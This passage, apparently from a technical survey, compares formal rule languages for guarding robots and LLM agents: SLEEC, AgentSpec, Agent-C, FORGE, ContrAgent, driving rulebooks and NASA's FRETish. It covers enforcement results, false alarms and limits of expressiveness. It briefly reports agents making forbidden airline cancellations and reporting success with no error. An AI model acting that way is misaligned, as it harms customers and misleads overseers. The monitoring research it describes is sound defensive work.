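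Some preferences become known only after a robot arrives in someone's home. Calinescu and colleagues say that an agent would have to notice signs that different norms apply and update its behaviour, and that keeping the guarantees from earlier checks remains difficult. They cite *Norm-aware workflow adaptation for autonomous agents*, a 2025 paper by A. L. Partis and several of SLEEC's developers, as work on this problem. Olson and Salas-Damian (2025), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms*, propose a way to plan around changing norms, which they say produces "adaptive guard rails". Letting a robot adapt its norms makes review harder. If it infers a new norm from how a family behaves, no lawyer or ethicist has approved that norm, and the family may not know that the robot has adopted it.

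### AgentSpec: when to step in

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, such as one to cancel an airline booking. A separate program can inspect each call before it takes effect, even if nobody can explain why the model made it.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce a small language for such inspections. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The user means their son, but the agent might pick a colleague with the same name. This rule guards against the mistake:

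```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The rule is triggered when the agent tries to make a transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the recipient is not a family member, the agent must ask the user to confirm. Other rules can instead stop the agent, prompt the language model to reconsider, or carry out a fixed action. AgentSpec rules specify when and how to intervene, unlike SLEEC rules, which describe how the machine should behave.

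Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a household robot, using rules based on descriptions of the hazards in the test set. Across ten categories of hazardous tasks, the robot carried out as many as 79% of the tasks in a single category without the rules, and none in any category with them. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The test shows that AgentSpec can express the rules needed for these hazards, but it does not show that the rules would catch hazards their writers had not seen.

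Tests with a coding agent gave a better idea of how often the rules raise false alarms. Given risky instructions, the agent wrote 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Wang and colleagues reviewed the flagged programs by hand and judged 58 of them (17%) harmless. Their headline result is that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs, but this figure appears to leave out two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the fault the rules were meant to detect.

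They also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules kept a simulated car within the law in five of eight scenarios, while rules adapted from earlier research did so in all eight. For the household robot, the paper's abstract reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for the model's rules, which would mean they missed 29% of the hazards. A table in the same paper gives 95.56% as the share of hazards caught. Newer models would probably write better rules, but someone would still need to know which of the two figures for hazards caught is correct.

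### Agent-C: checking the order of actions

Many rules depend on what an agent has already done. A shop's agent, for example, should confirm who a customer is before it opens their order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a language with terms such as `Before`, `After`, `Forall` and `Exists`. Two of their examples concern files:

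```
Before(read(file = f1), True, open(file = f2), f1 == f2)
After(open(file = f1), True, close(file = f2), f1 == f2)
```

The `Before` line requires the agent to have opened a file before reading it. The `After` line requires it to close any file it opens. `True` means the constraint applies to every file.

Agent-C checks a tool call while the language model is producing it:

1. It reads the name of the tool and the details of the call as the model generates them.
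2. It looks up any facts that the rule needs, such as who placed an order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and uses a satisfiability checker to test the result against the rules.
4. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the call if the model's internal probabilities are available. With most commercial models, it has to restart the call, which uses more computing.

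Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Compliance with the policies rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The method should produce perfect compliance if the formal rules match the policies. Less predictably, the share of tasks the agents completed while following the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

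### FORGE: using the history behind an action

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, which proposed the coverage and faithfulness checks for translated rules, also presents a system called FORGE that enforces them. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others. Before an agent acts, FORGE evaluates rules in Datalog against this history. One airline rule, slightly shortened, reads:

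```
Deny(a) :-
  is_tool(a, "book_reservation"),
  tool_arg(a, "total_baggages") > 0,
  not UserRequestedBags().
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". The rule blocks a booking that includes bags if the customer did not ask for any. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the denial applies.

In another test, several agents worked together to assess possible side effects of medicines. They needed a supervisor's approval to consult official drug labels, and approval for one agent's session did not carry over to the next. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports 40 unapproved consultations in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. The agents reached the right answer in every run either way. Runs averaged 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 without it, because blocked agents had to get approval and try again.

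### Duties that an agent can neglect

These systems are better at blocking an action until a condition is met than at making sure a required action happens. An AgentSpec rule can start a fixed action when an event happens, but its grammar cannot express deadlines. If a model under Agent-C tries to finish while a file is still open, Agent-C can end the session with an error, but the file stays open. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, point out that a FORGE rule can require something to happen before an action, but not after it.

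Their own system, ContrAgent, does allow a rule to require a later response. It compiles each rule into a small state machine that can check actions as they happen or score a recorded session afterwards. If the agent has not responded, ContrAgent reports a failure only when the session ends. That may be enough for auditing refunds, but when a person is lying on the floor, the call has to happen while it can still help.

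### Benefits and false alarms

Rules that block actions have often made customer service agents more useful, though they made AgentSpec's household robot less useful.

| Rules enforced by | Tasks | Completed without rules | Completed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Safe household tasks | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Agent-C | Customer service, GPT-5 | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| FORGE | Airline, average of three models | 74.7% | 81.5% |
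| FORGE | Shop, average of three models | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Simple gates | Airline, GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |

The last row comes from *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), which also explains why blocking can help. The airline's cancellation tool cancels any booking it is asked to, even if the airline's policy forbids it, and the agent sees no error and reports success. In 78% of the failures Reddy and colleagues observed, the records ended up wrong without any error message. They added four gates, short programs that compare a proposed change with the airline's records. If a gate rejects the change, the agent gets a reason and can try something else.

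Reddy and colleagues found almost the same improvement when they repeated the test with three times as many trials. Success rose most, from 13.8% to 33.1%, in tasks where a gate blocked something. Most of these tasks still failed, because the correct cancellation still has to be completed after a wrong one is blocked.

The gates added little in a shop whose tools already blocked forbidden changes. This may also explain why FORGE helped more with the airline than with the shop. Some models can also do worse even when the average improves. On the airline tasks, FORGE raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 63% to 77.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82.5% to 81%.

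The gates varied greatly in accuracy. The gate for cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a change, and accounted for almost all the improvement. Another gate was wrong in 95% of cases, because the policy allowed the changes it blocked. A team that looked only at the overall success rate would not notice this difference.

General rules cause more false alarms. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five rules intended for any agent. Each requires approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting something, paying someone or sending information outside. When they applied the rules to recorded runs, at least one rule raised an alarm in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). The rate was 11% for travel tasks and 79% for banking, where ordinary work consists largely of payments.

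The rules were reasonable, but the logs lacked the information needed to apply them. They recorded no approvals, so "no payment without approval" became "no payment". They also recorded no times, so a rule could not require a recent approval. Kekatos and colleagues therefore propose twelve fields that every agent's log should contain.

Matching the words in a rule to the names in a log caused further errors. An early version of their program treated the letters "ack", presumably short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so it was misled by the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a related mistake reduced the false alarms only slightly, from 31.7% to 29.3%.

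The study used recordings, so the rules did not interrupt anyone's work. In a live system, a rule that asked users to confirm the action in four out of five ordinary banking tasks would probably lead them to agree without reading.

### Who writes and reviews these rules

| Language | Who wrote the rules in published tests | Where the rules came from |
|---|---|---|
| SLEEC | Lawyers, ethicists and other experts, with engineers | Principles and discussion |
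| AgentSpec | Researchers or a language model | Descriptions of hazards, and traffic laws |
| Agent-C | Researchers, with a language model as an option | Written customer-service policies |
| FORGE | Researchers, with a language model as an option | Written business policies, and rules on access to data |

None of the three papers on the newer languages describes lawyers, ethicists or ordinary users helping to design the language. This fits a wider pattern that De Vos, Fornara and colleagues describe in their introduction to a seminar on machine-readable policies. They place such policies between social or legal norms and technical mechanisms, but say that computing has mostly studied them from the technical side.

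Leaving lawyers out of this work is defensible, because an airline's policy, like the statutes that Catala translates, already settles the norm. AgentSpec also gives ordinary users a role that SLEEC does not, since they can approve or refuse a particular action knowing the facts of the case. However, they have no say in which actions the agent asks them about.

Someone still needs to check the translation carefully, as two of Kamath and colleagues' examples show. The shop's policy lets customers verify their identity with either an email address or a name and postcode, but the sample rule accepts only the email address. The policy also allows refunds to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". The formal condition accepts any payment method with `gift_card` in its name, without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful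 translation, but a lawyer comparing the two texts might well have noticed that the condition omits the word "existing".

Comparing the texts would not be enough for AgentSpec, because much of a rule's meaning is in Python functions that the rule only names. One rule lets a robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. Another depends on the function `is_to_family_member`. A lawyer could approve the rule from that name without learning whether the function counts a stepchild, a former spouse or a cousin as family.

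## What a small language can and cannot say, and what more would cost

AgentSpec's rules are short because much of their logic is in Python functions, and SLEEC's are short because much of theirs is in measures. A larger language could put more of that logic in the rules, where a lawyer would see it. But a larger language is usually harder for people to read and for programs to check. Comparing languages on expressiveness, ease of review and ease of checking requires a separate test for each.

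A language can express a norm if, given a fixed list of events and measures, some set of its rules permits exactly the runs that the norm permits. The list has to stay fixed because an engineer could otherwise add a measure that encodes the whole norm. One can show that a language cannot express a norm by finding two runs that the norm treats differently but its rules cannot distinguish. For example, an emergency call five seconds late is much better than one 20 minutes late, but under a SLEEC rule both are violations.

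Researchers could test how easily people can review rules in a language by asking them whether a short run of the system obeys a given rule. Without such results, claims that one language is easier to read than another rest on argument and known misreadings.

How easy rules are to check depends on whether the checking program is guaranteed to reach an answer, and on how its running time grows as people add rules, exceptions and longer deadlines.

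### What SLEEC leaves out

The grammar that Yaman and colleagues published has no construct for any of the following:

| Missing feature | A norm that needs it | Nearest substitute in SLEEC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Expose an undressed user in at most one request in 1,000 | None |
| Degrees of violation | If the call is late, make it as soon as possible | A chain of fallbacks, each with its own deadline |
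| Explicit permission | Near a fire, the drone may film whatever the other rules require | An exception in every rule about filming |
| Several people with different claims | Call for the resident who assents, but not for the one who refuses | Separate events and measures for each resident |
| Long histories | Stop asking once the user has refused twice today | A measure that counts refusals |
| Priority between rules | Report a fire even if someone who has fallen refuses help | Separate events for the two calls |

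SLEEC can use a probability as an input. A measure could give the chance that a person is nearby, and a rule could require an alarm when that chance is above 10%. The norm about exposing users limits how often exposure happens over many requests, so a single exposure does not break it. A SLEEC rule cannot express this limit because it applies to only one run at a time.

The drone's Rule4 shows why permissions matter. Yaman and colleagues explain that the drone may use its camera "without restrictions" above 35 °C, but the exception for heat cancels only Rule4. If Rule2 is in the same rule set, the drone must still sound its alarm within two seconds of filming someone near a fire. An explicit permission would override Rule2 as well.

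Troquard and colleagues use a post office queue as an example of several people with different claims. Ana has number 3, Bob has 4 and Luc has 5. Ana has agreed to let blind people go first, and Luc, who is blind, has asked for priority. At turn 3 the system calls Luc and thanks Ana. Troquard and colleagues write this in Prolog, where one rule can apply to any two people who meet the conditions. In SLEEC, the writers would have to name every pair who might swap, and a queue of 30 people has 435 pairs.

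The Prolog version also has a gap, because it calls Luc early but leaves everyone's number unchanged. Unless another part of the system gives Ana number 5, Luc will be called again at turn 5 and Ana will never be called.

SLEEC rules constrain what happens after a trigger, so they depend on measures for anything that happened earlier. The Datalog rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* can refer to earlier events directly. One of them marks an event as tainted if it depends on another tainted event, which covers chains of any length.

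Priority between rules is the omission that has already caused trouble. In the ALMI guardrails, Calinescu and colleagues let the smoke alarm override a refusal of help as a "higher-priority trigger". SLEEC cannot express that priority, even with an exception in R3.

### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a language that ranks rules by priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, because a car often cannot obey every rule at once.

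A rule in a rulebook is a function that gives each possible outcome a score. Zero means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations. A speed limit of 45 km/h could score 1 for any speeding, but then a car that had to break the limit would not lower its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess speed. By the second measure, ten seconds above the limit would score 50 if the top speed was 50 km/h and 200 if it was 65 km/h. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car still brakes when it cannot avoid a crash.

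The rulebook also ranks the rules. One rule may be above another, level with it, or have no stated relation to it, an arrangement that mathematicians call a pre-order. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if every rule on which *x* does worse is outranked by a rule on which *x* does better:

```
x ≲ y   if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y),
        there is a higher rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)
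```

Suppose an obstacle blocks the car's lane. The table is based on an example from Censi and colleagues and leaves out one of their four routes.

| Manoeuvre | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle | Length of route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longer |
| Swing out across the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

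The rule against being blocked comes first and the rule about length comes last. Between them are the rules on clearance and lane keeping, which the rulebook does not rank against each other. Squeezing past and swinging out both beat staying behind, because they do better on the top rule. Neither beats the other, because squeezing past is worse on clearance, swinging out is worse on lane keeping, and no higher rule separates them. The rulebook therefore leaves the choice to the manufacturer. Ranking lane keeping above clearance makes the car squeeze past, and the opposite ranking makes it swing out. Censi and colleagues got both results from the planning software of a Renault Zoe.

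They allow three ways to refine a rulebook:

- rank two rules that had no stated order
- merge two rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with weights
- add a new rule below all the others.

Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses an existing preference between two outcomes. A regulator could therefore publish a basic rulebook, and countries and manufacturers could add to it without reversing the preferences it sets. They want national or global regulations to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate.

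Merging rules requires deciding how to weight them against each other. One test added a score for changing lanes close to a junction to a score for sharp turning, multiplied by a constant. The proof allows any positive constant, but different constants produced different routes. Someone reading the ranking would see two rules of equal importance but not how much sharp turning counted the same as a given distance from the junction.

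The ranking can also lead to choices that many people would dispute. In another test, the car is travelling at 9.5 metres a second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. The car may brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needs almost 13 metres to stop and will hit one of them. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the other lane, where it has more room to brake and crashes more gently. If avoiding collisions that are its own fault ranks higher, the car stays in its lane and crashes harder into a vehicle driving on the wrong side.

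In a strict ranking, no breach of a lower rule, however serious, can outweigh a breach of a higher one. If a car's only two rules ranked avoiding crashes that are its own fault above avoiding other crashes, it would accept any crash that was someone else's fault to avoid a scratch that was its own fault. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their full ranking, which would prevent the worst of these choices.

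### One ranking and four manoeuvres

The original rulebooks score an outcome once everything in it is known, including what other people did, but a car has to choose what to do before then. Wongpiromsarn, who co-wrote the original paper, makes this criticism in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), and gives each rule a way of measuring risk and a threshold below which the risk is acceptable.

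In the example, a car is travelling at 15 metres a second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. Some of them may take braking as an invitation to cross. The collision score is the square of the car's speed when it hits someone.

| Manoeuvre | Chance that someone steps out | Collision score if they do | Other rules affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Brake gently | 1% | 175 | Traffic flow, slightly |
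| Brake hard and stop | 2% | 0 | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Keep going but move over by 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | Lane keeping |

Gentle braking makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping going does, but a little less severe, so its average collision score is 1.75, compared with 0.225. The hard stop only just works, because a car braking at the rate in the example needs exactly 25 metres to stop.

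The ranking puts avoiding pedestrians first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them. Each of the four manoeuvres is the best choice under some setting of the risk measures and thresholds, so a regulator who approved only the ranking would have approved all four. If a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision is allowed, the car keeps going. Under a stricter limit, it stops or moves over, depending on whether it is allowed to be a metre out of position. If only the worst case counts, and a collision score of 175 is acceptable but 225 is not, it brakes gently.

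Without the thresholds, the smallest difference in collision risk would decide every choice, and the lower rules would hardly ever matter. Wongpiromsarn accepts that no manoeuvre is best for everyone, and cites earlier research in which people disagreed about how a car should drive. But somebody has to choose the thresholds, and the ranking does not show what they chose.

Other researchers have adapted rulebooks for planning software. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the original ranking, in which some rules have no stated order. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sorts all the rules into ranked classes. If two routes violate rules in the same top class, the better route is the one whose worst violation in that class has the lower score. This makes more routes comparable, but it requires putting the scores of different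 rules on a common scale, where a metre out of lane can score higher or lower than a second of speeding.

*Lexicographic Descent* (2024) turns a ranking into a weighted sum, which standard optimisation methods can handle. But a weighted sum can let a lower-ranked rule outweigh a higher one. If collisions have a weight of 100 and comfort a weight of 1, a discomfort score of 200 outweighs a collision score of 1. The method has a setting that shrinks the lower weights relative to the higher ones until this can no longer happen for the two decisions being compared.

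### Ranking rules or writing exceptions

Ranking the rules would solve the ALMI robot's problem with fire calls. Suppose R2, the smoke alarm rule, ranks above R3, the rule on refusals. The robot gets a point under R2 for each second a fire call is late, and a point under R3 for each call it makes within four minutes of a refusal. Someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, so the call is due by minute 3. Calling in time scores 0 on R2 and 1 on R3. Waiting until just after minute 4 scores about 60 on R2 and 0 on R3. Because R2 ranks higher, the robot calls in time, and nobody has to shorten the period for which it respects a refusal.

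The same ranking has a less obvious result if the alarm sounds at minute 3. The fire call is due by minute 5, so the robot can wait until just after minute 4 and score 0 on both rules. A lawyer who read the ranking as "fires come first" would probably not expect the robot to delay the call by a minute.

For large rule sets, a ranking is easier to review than a set of exceptions. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in use, and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They would arrange these in about a dozen priority groups, whose order a committee could debate. Writing exceptions for 200 rules would mean considering up to 19,900 pairs.

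But the right order of priority often depends on the situation. In the medication example from Townsend and colleagues, preventing harm comes before autonomy for insulin but after it for a vitamin tablet. A rulebook can express this only by splitting a rule into one for critical medicine and one for everything else, which is another way of writing an exception. In SLEEC, the circumstances are written next to the duty, where a nurse can object to them.

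The two approaches also treat contradictions differently. When SLEEC rules conflict, a checker can report it and people have to decide what to do. A rulebook has no contradictions, because it ranks the rules and the car always takes the least bad outcome available. This is better when the car has half a second to act, but worse during review, because a badly chosen ranking produces no error message. On balance, reviewers can see more of the decisions when rules are written with exceptions, while a ranking lets the machine resolve conflicts that nobody foresaw.

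Adding a rule also has different effects in SLEEC and in a rulebook. A new SLEEC rule can forbid or require more, and may create a conflict, but it never permits something that the other rules forbid. Only a new exception inside an existing rule can do that. In a rulebook, a new rule at the bottom of the ranking only settles choices that the existing rules left open. Censi and colleagues warn that adding one anywhere else is "potentially destructive". For example, if a horse is standing beside the other lane, a new high-ranking rule about farm animals could reverse the choice to swing out around the obstacle, even though the rules on clearance and lane keeping are unchanged.

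A small addition to SLEEC could provide some of the benefits of both. A line such as `R2 overrides R3` would record the priority that the ALMI guardrail already applies. Few such lines would be needed, since Feng and colleagues found 20 situational conflicts in nine systems, about two per system. The checker should still report each conflict that a priority resolves, so people can see what they have decided.

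### FRETish, NASA's structured English

FRETish is a restricted form of English that NASA developed for requirements in safety-critical systems. People write it in a program called FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*, give the example of an aircraft that must warn of an intruder within 3 seconds of its coming closer than 250 feet horizontally and 50 feet vertically. A FRETish requirement has five fields:

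| Field | In the aircraft example | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | While in flight | No |
| Condition | The intruder is within both distances | No |
| Component | The aircraft | Yes |
| Timing | Within 3 seconds | No |
| Response | Raise the warning | Yes |

Here is the drone's duty to warn bystanders in SLEEC, in FRETish and in two forms of temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about time:

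```
SLEEC
  when CameraStart and personNearby
  then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds

FRETish
  when camera_start & person_nearby
  the drone shall within 2 seconds satisfy sound_alarm

Temporal logic, looking forward
  G ( camera_start ∧ person_nearby → F[0,2] sound_alarm )

Temporal logic, looking back
  H ( O[2,2] (camera_start ∧ person_nearby) → O[0,2] sound_alarm )
```

`G` means "at every moment", and `F[0,2]` means "at some moment in the next two seconds". In the last version, `H` means "at every moment so far" and `O` means "at some earlier moment within these limits". That version requires that whenever the camera started near a person exactly two seconds ago, the alarm has sounded since. Programs that monitor a running machine usually work with that version because they only have a record of the past.

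Most lawyers could probably read the first two versions but not the last two. FRET translates FRETish into temporal logic automatically. The formula it produces is longer than these, because `when` in FRETish refers only to the moment a condition becomes true. Conrad and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the translation preserves the meaning of the FRETish original. For SLEEC, the Toronto group's proof covers only the translation from rules already rewritten without "unless".

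SLEEC's only timing construct is `within`, while FRETish has ten, including `until`, `before`, `always` and `never`. In FRETish, it is easy to write a requirement to keep the curtains closed until the user is dressed. FRETish also has scopes, which can limit a requirement to one phase of operation, such as flight.

SLEEC's camera rule gives no warning to the bystander who walks up after the camera has started. FRETish can handle this case because its triggers are conditions and need not include an event. The engineer can replace `camera_start` with `camera_on`, so that the combined condition becomes true when the person arrives. This does not help a second bystander who arrives while the first is still there, because the condition is already true and does not trigger the requirement again.

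Scopes can also surprise readers, because a requirement no longer applies if its scope ends before the deadline. With the scope "in flight", a drone that started filming someone and landed a second later would not have to sound its alarm.

FRETish is more expressive than SLEEC for timing but less convenient for exceptions. It has no `unless` or `otherwise`, so a writer has to state each exception as a separate requirement and repeat the conditions.

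### SLEEC rules inside FRET

*SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) presents a tool that adds SLEEC rules to FRET. The rules use FRETish scopes and timings and the wording "unless ... in which case". The tool translates a rule with *n* exceptions into *n* + 1 FRETish requirements. Users can read these but not edit them, and the tool rewrites them when the original rule changes. This keeps the rule that the lawyer approved linked to the requirements that the program checks.

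SLEECinFRET's translation follows Troquard and colleagues' reading of exceptions, so Rule4 requires an alarm when a building is hot and deserted, which it does not under the York semantics. A team that moved its rules from the York tool to SLEECinFRET could therefore change their meaning without editing them.

The most useful addition is a check for realizability. A set of rules is consistent if at least one run obeys all of them, but realizable only if some machine could obey them all whatever happens around it. R2 and R3 are consistent, since a day without falls or fires satisfies both, but they are not realizable, because someone may fall and refuse help a minute before the smoke alarm sounds. The Toronto search for situational conflicts uses a simpler method to find the same kind of problem, but it can miss some cases.

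Mirani and colleagues demonstrate the check with a robot in a nursing home. One requirement forbids the robot to open the window in freezing weather. A SLEEC rule requires it to open the window when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. The tool reports that the two are unrealizable together and gives the example of a user asking on a freezing day. Mirani and colleagues repair the rule by making it apply only when the temperature is above the threshold.

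The tool also generated 13 test cases from this example, each a short run that satisfies or violates a requirement. Engineers would use these to test software, but lawyers could also read them and say whether each verdict matches what they meant. This would be a practical way to get the approved example runs needed to resolve SLEEC's ambiguities.

SLEECinFRET does not support `otherwise`, so it cannot handle the rule on abandoned dressing. It does not check for redundant rules or for harms that the rules fail to prevent, and Mirani and colleagues did not test it with lawyers or ethicists.

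### What checking costs

A set of *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of rules means about four times as many pairs to check. The nine systems that Feng and colleagues studied had about 26 rules each. For 26 rules, checking every pair would take 325 checks, every group of three another 2,600, and every group of four another 14,950. The Toronto method avoids this growth by checking the whole set in one search, although that search can become slow.

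Longer deadlines can increase the computation each check needs. The York tool counts time in seconds, so for two rules with deadlines of four and five minutes it may have to consider 240 × 300 = 72,000 combinations of remaining time. Making both deadlines eight times as long increases the number of combinations 64-fold, to about 4.6 million.

More expressive languages also tend to have harder worst cases:

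| Language or logic | Question | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| SLEEC without time | Do the rules always imply a given duty? | coNP-complete, so no known method is always fast |
| tock-CSP with finite ranges | Do two rules conflict? | Always finishes, but the number of states multiplies |
| FOL* | Can a formula be true? | No program can answer this for every formula |
| Linear temporal logic | Are the requirements consistent? | Memory grows at most polynomially, but time may grow exponentially |
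| Linear temporal logic | Are the requirements realizable? | Time may grow doubly exponentially |
| Datalog | Does a fixed policy allow this action? | Always finishes, in time polynomial in the number of recorded facts |
| Rulebook of *n* rules | Is one known outcome at least as good as another? | At most about *n*² comparisons |

Doubly exponential growth means something like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is 256 when *n* is 3 and more than four billion when *n* is 5. But worst cases are a poor guide to everyday performance. FOL* has the worst entry in the table, yet the Toronto checker, which uses it, finished each of the nine systems in less than a minute. SLEEC rules use only a small part of that logic. The entry for rulebooks looks low because it leaves out the hard part, which is predicting outcomes and searching through all the routes a car could take.

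### Whether the difficulty goes away

A small language is easier for reviewers to learn. A lawyer who has learned `when`, `then`, `within`, `unless` and `otherwise` knows almost every construct in SLEEC. The language also requires writers to list every measure in the definitions block, which gives reviewers a list of terms to ask about. A clinician can review the definition of distress once for all the rules that use it, and a lawyer can concentrate on what the robot should do about it. Ordinary program code makes this division of work difficult because it mixes definitions with duties.

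The opposing argument is that the small language only moves the difficulty somewhere the lawyer does not look. Almost everything SLEEC leaves out can come back as a measure, whether it is a count of refusals, a probability or a record of who agreed to what. This rule takes the process to its limit:

```
when ActionProposed then BlockAction
unless actionIsEthical
```

A rule that relies on a measure called `actionIsEthical` is short, anyone can read it, and a checker would find nothing wrong with it. But it leaves whoever programs the measure to decide what is ethical. Real rules are much better, but a measure such as `userDistressed` still leaves a smaller judgement to the programmer. The nine systems had about 25 measures each, almost as many as they had rules, so someone who approves only the rules has approved perhaps half of what determines the robot's behaviour.

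A larger language would not remove this problem. Rulebooks can express degrees and priorities, but the car's behaviour then depends on scores, weights and thresholds that are at least as hard for a lawyer to judge as SLEEC's measures. In FRETish, someone still has to define `person_nearby`. Every rule language relies on definitions made outside it, and the practical question is which decisions should be in the rules and which in the definitions.

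A reasonable test for putting a decision in the rules is whether stakeholders would want to argue about it. They probably have no view on how to filter a heart-rate signal, so an engineer can settle that in code. They may well care how many refusals the robot should accept before it stops asking, so that number should be in the rule (`refusalsToday >= 2`) and not inside a measure called `userHasRefusedEnough`. SLEEC already allows this, and it makes the rule only a few words longer.

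By the same test, `until` and priority between rules are the best candidates to add to SLEEC. People already want to say "until the user is dressed" and "fire calls come first", but currently have to choose an arbitrary number of minutes for the first and leave the second to the engineers. In FRETish, `until` is both readable and checkable. Probability is a weaker candidate, because someone would have to test the robot to establish that it meets a limit of one exposure in 1,000 requests, and a reader could not tell from the rule whether anyone had done so.
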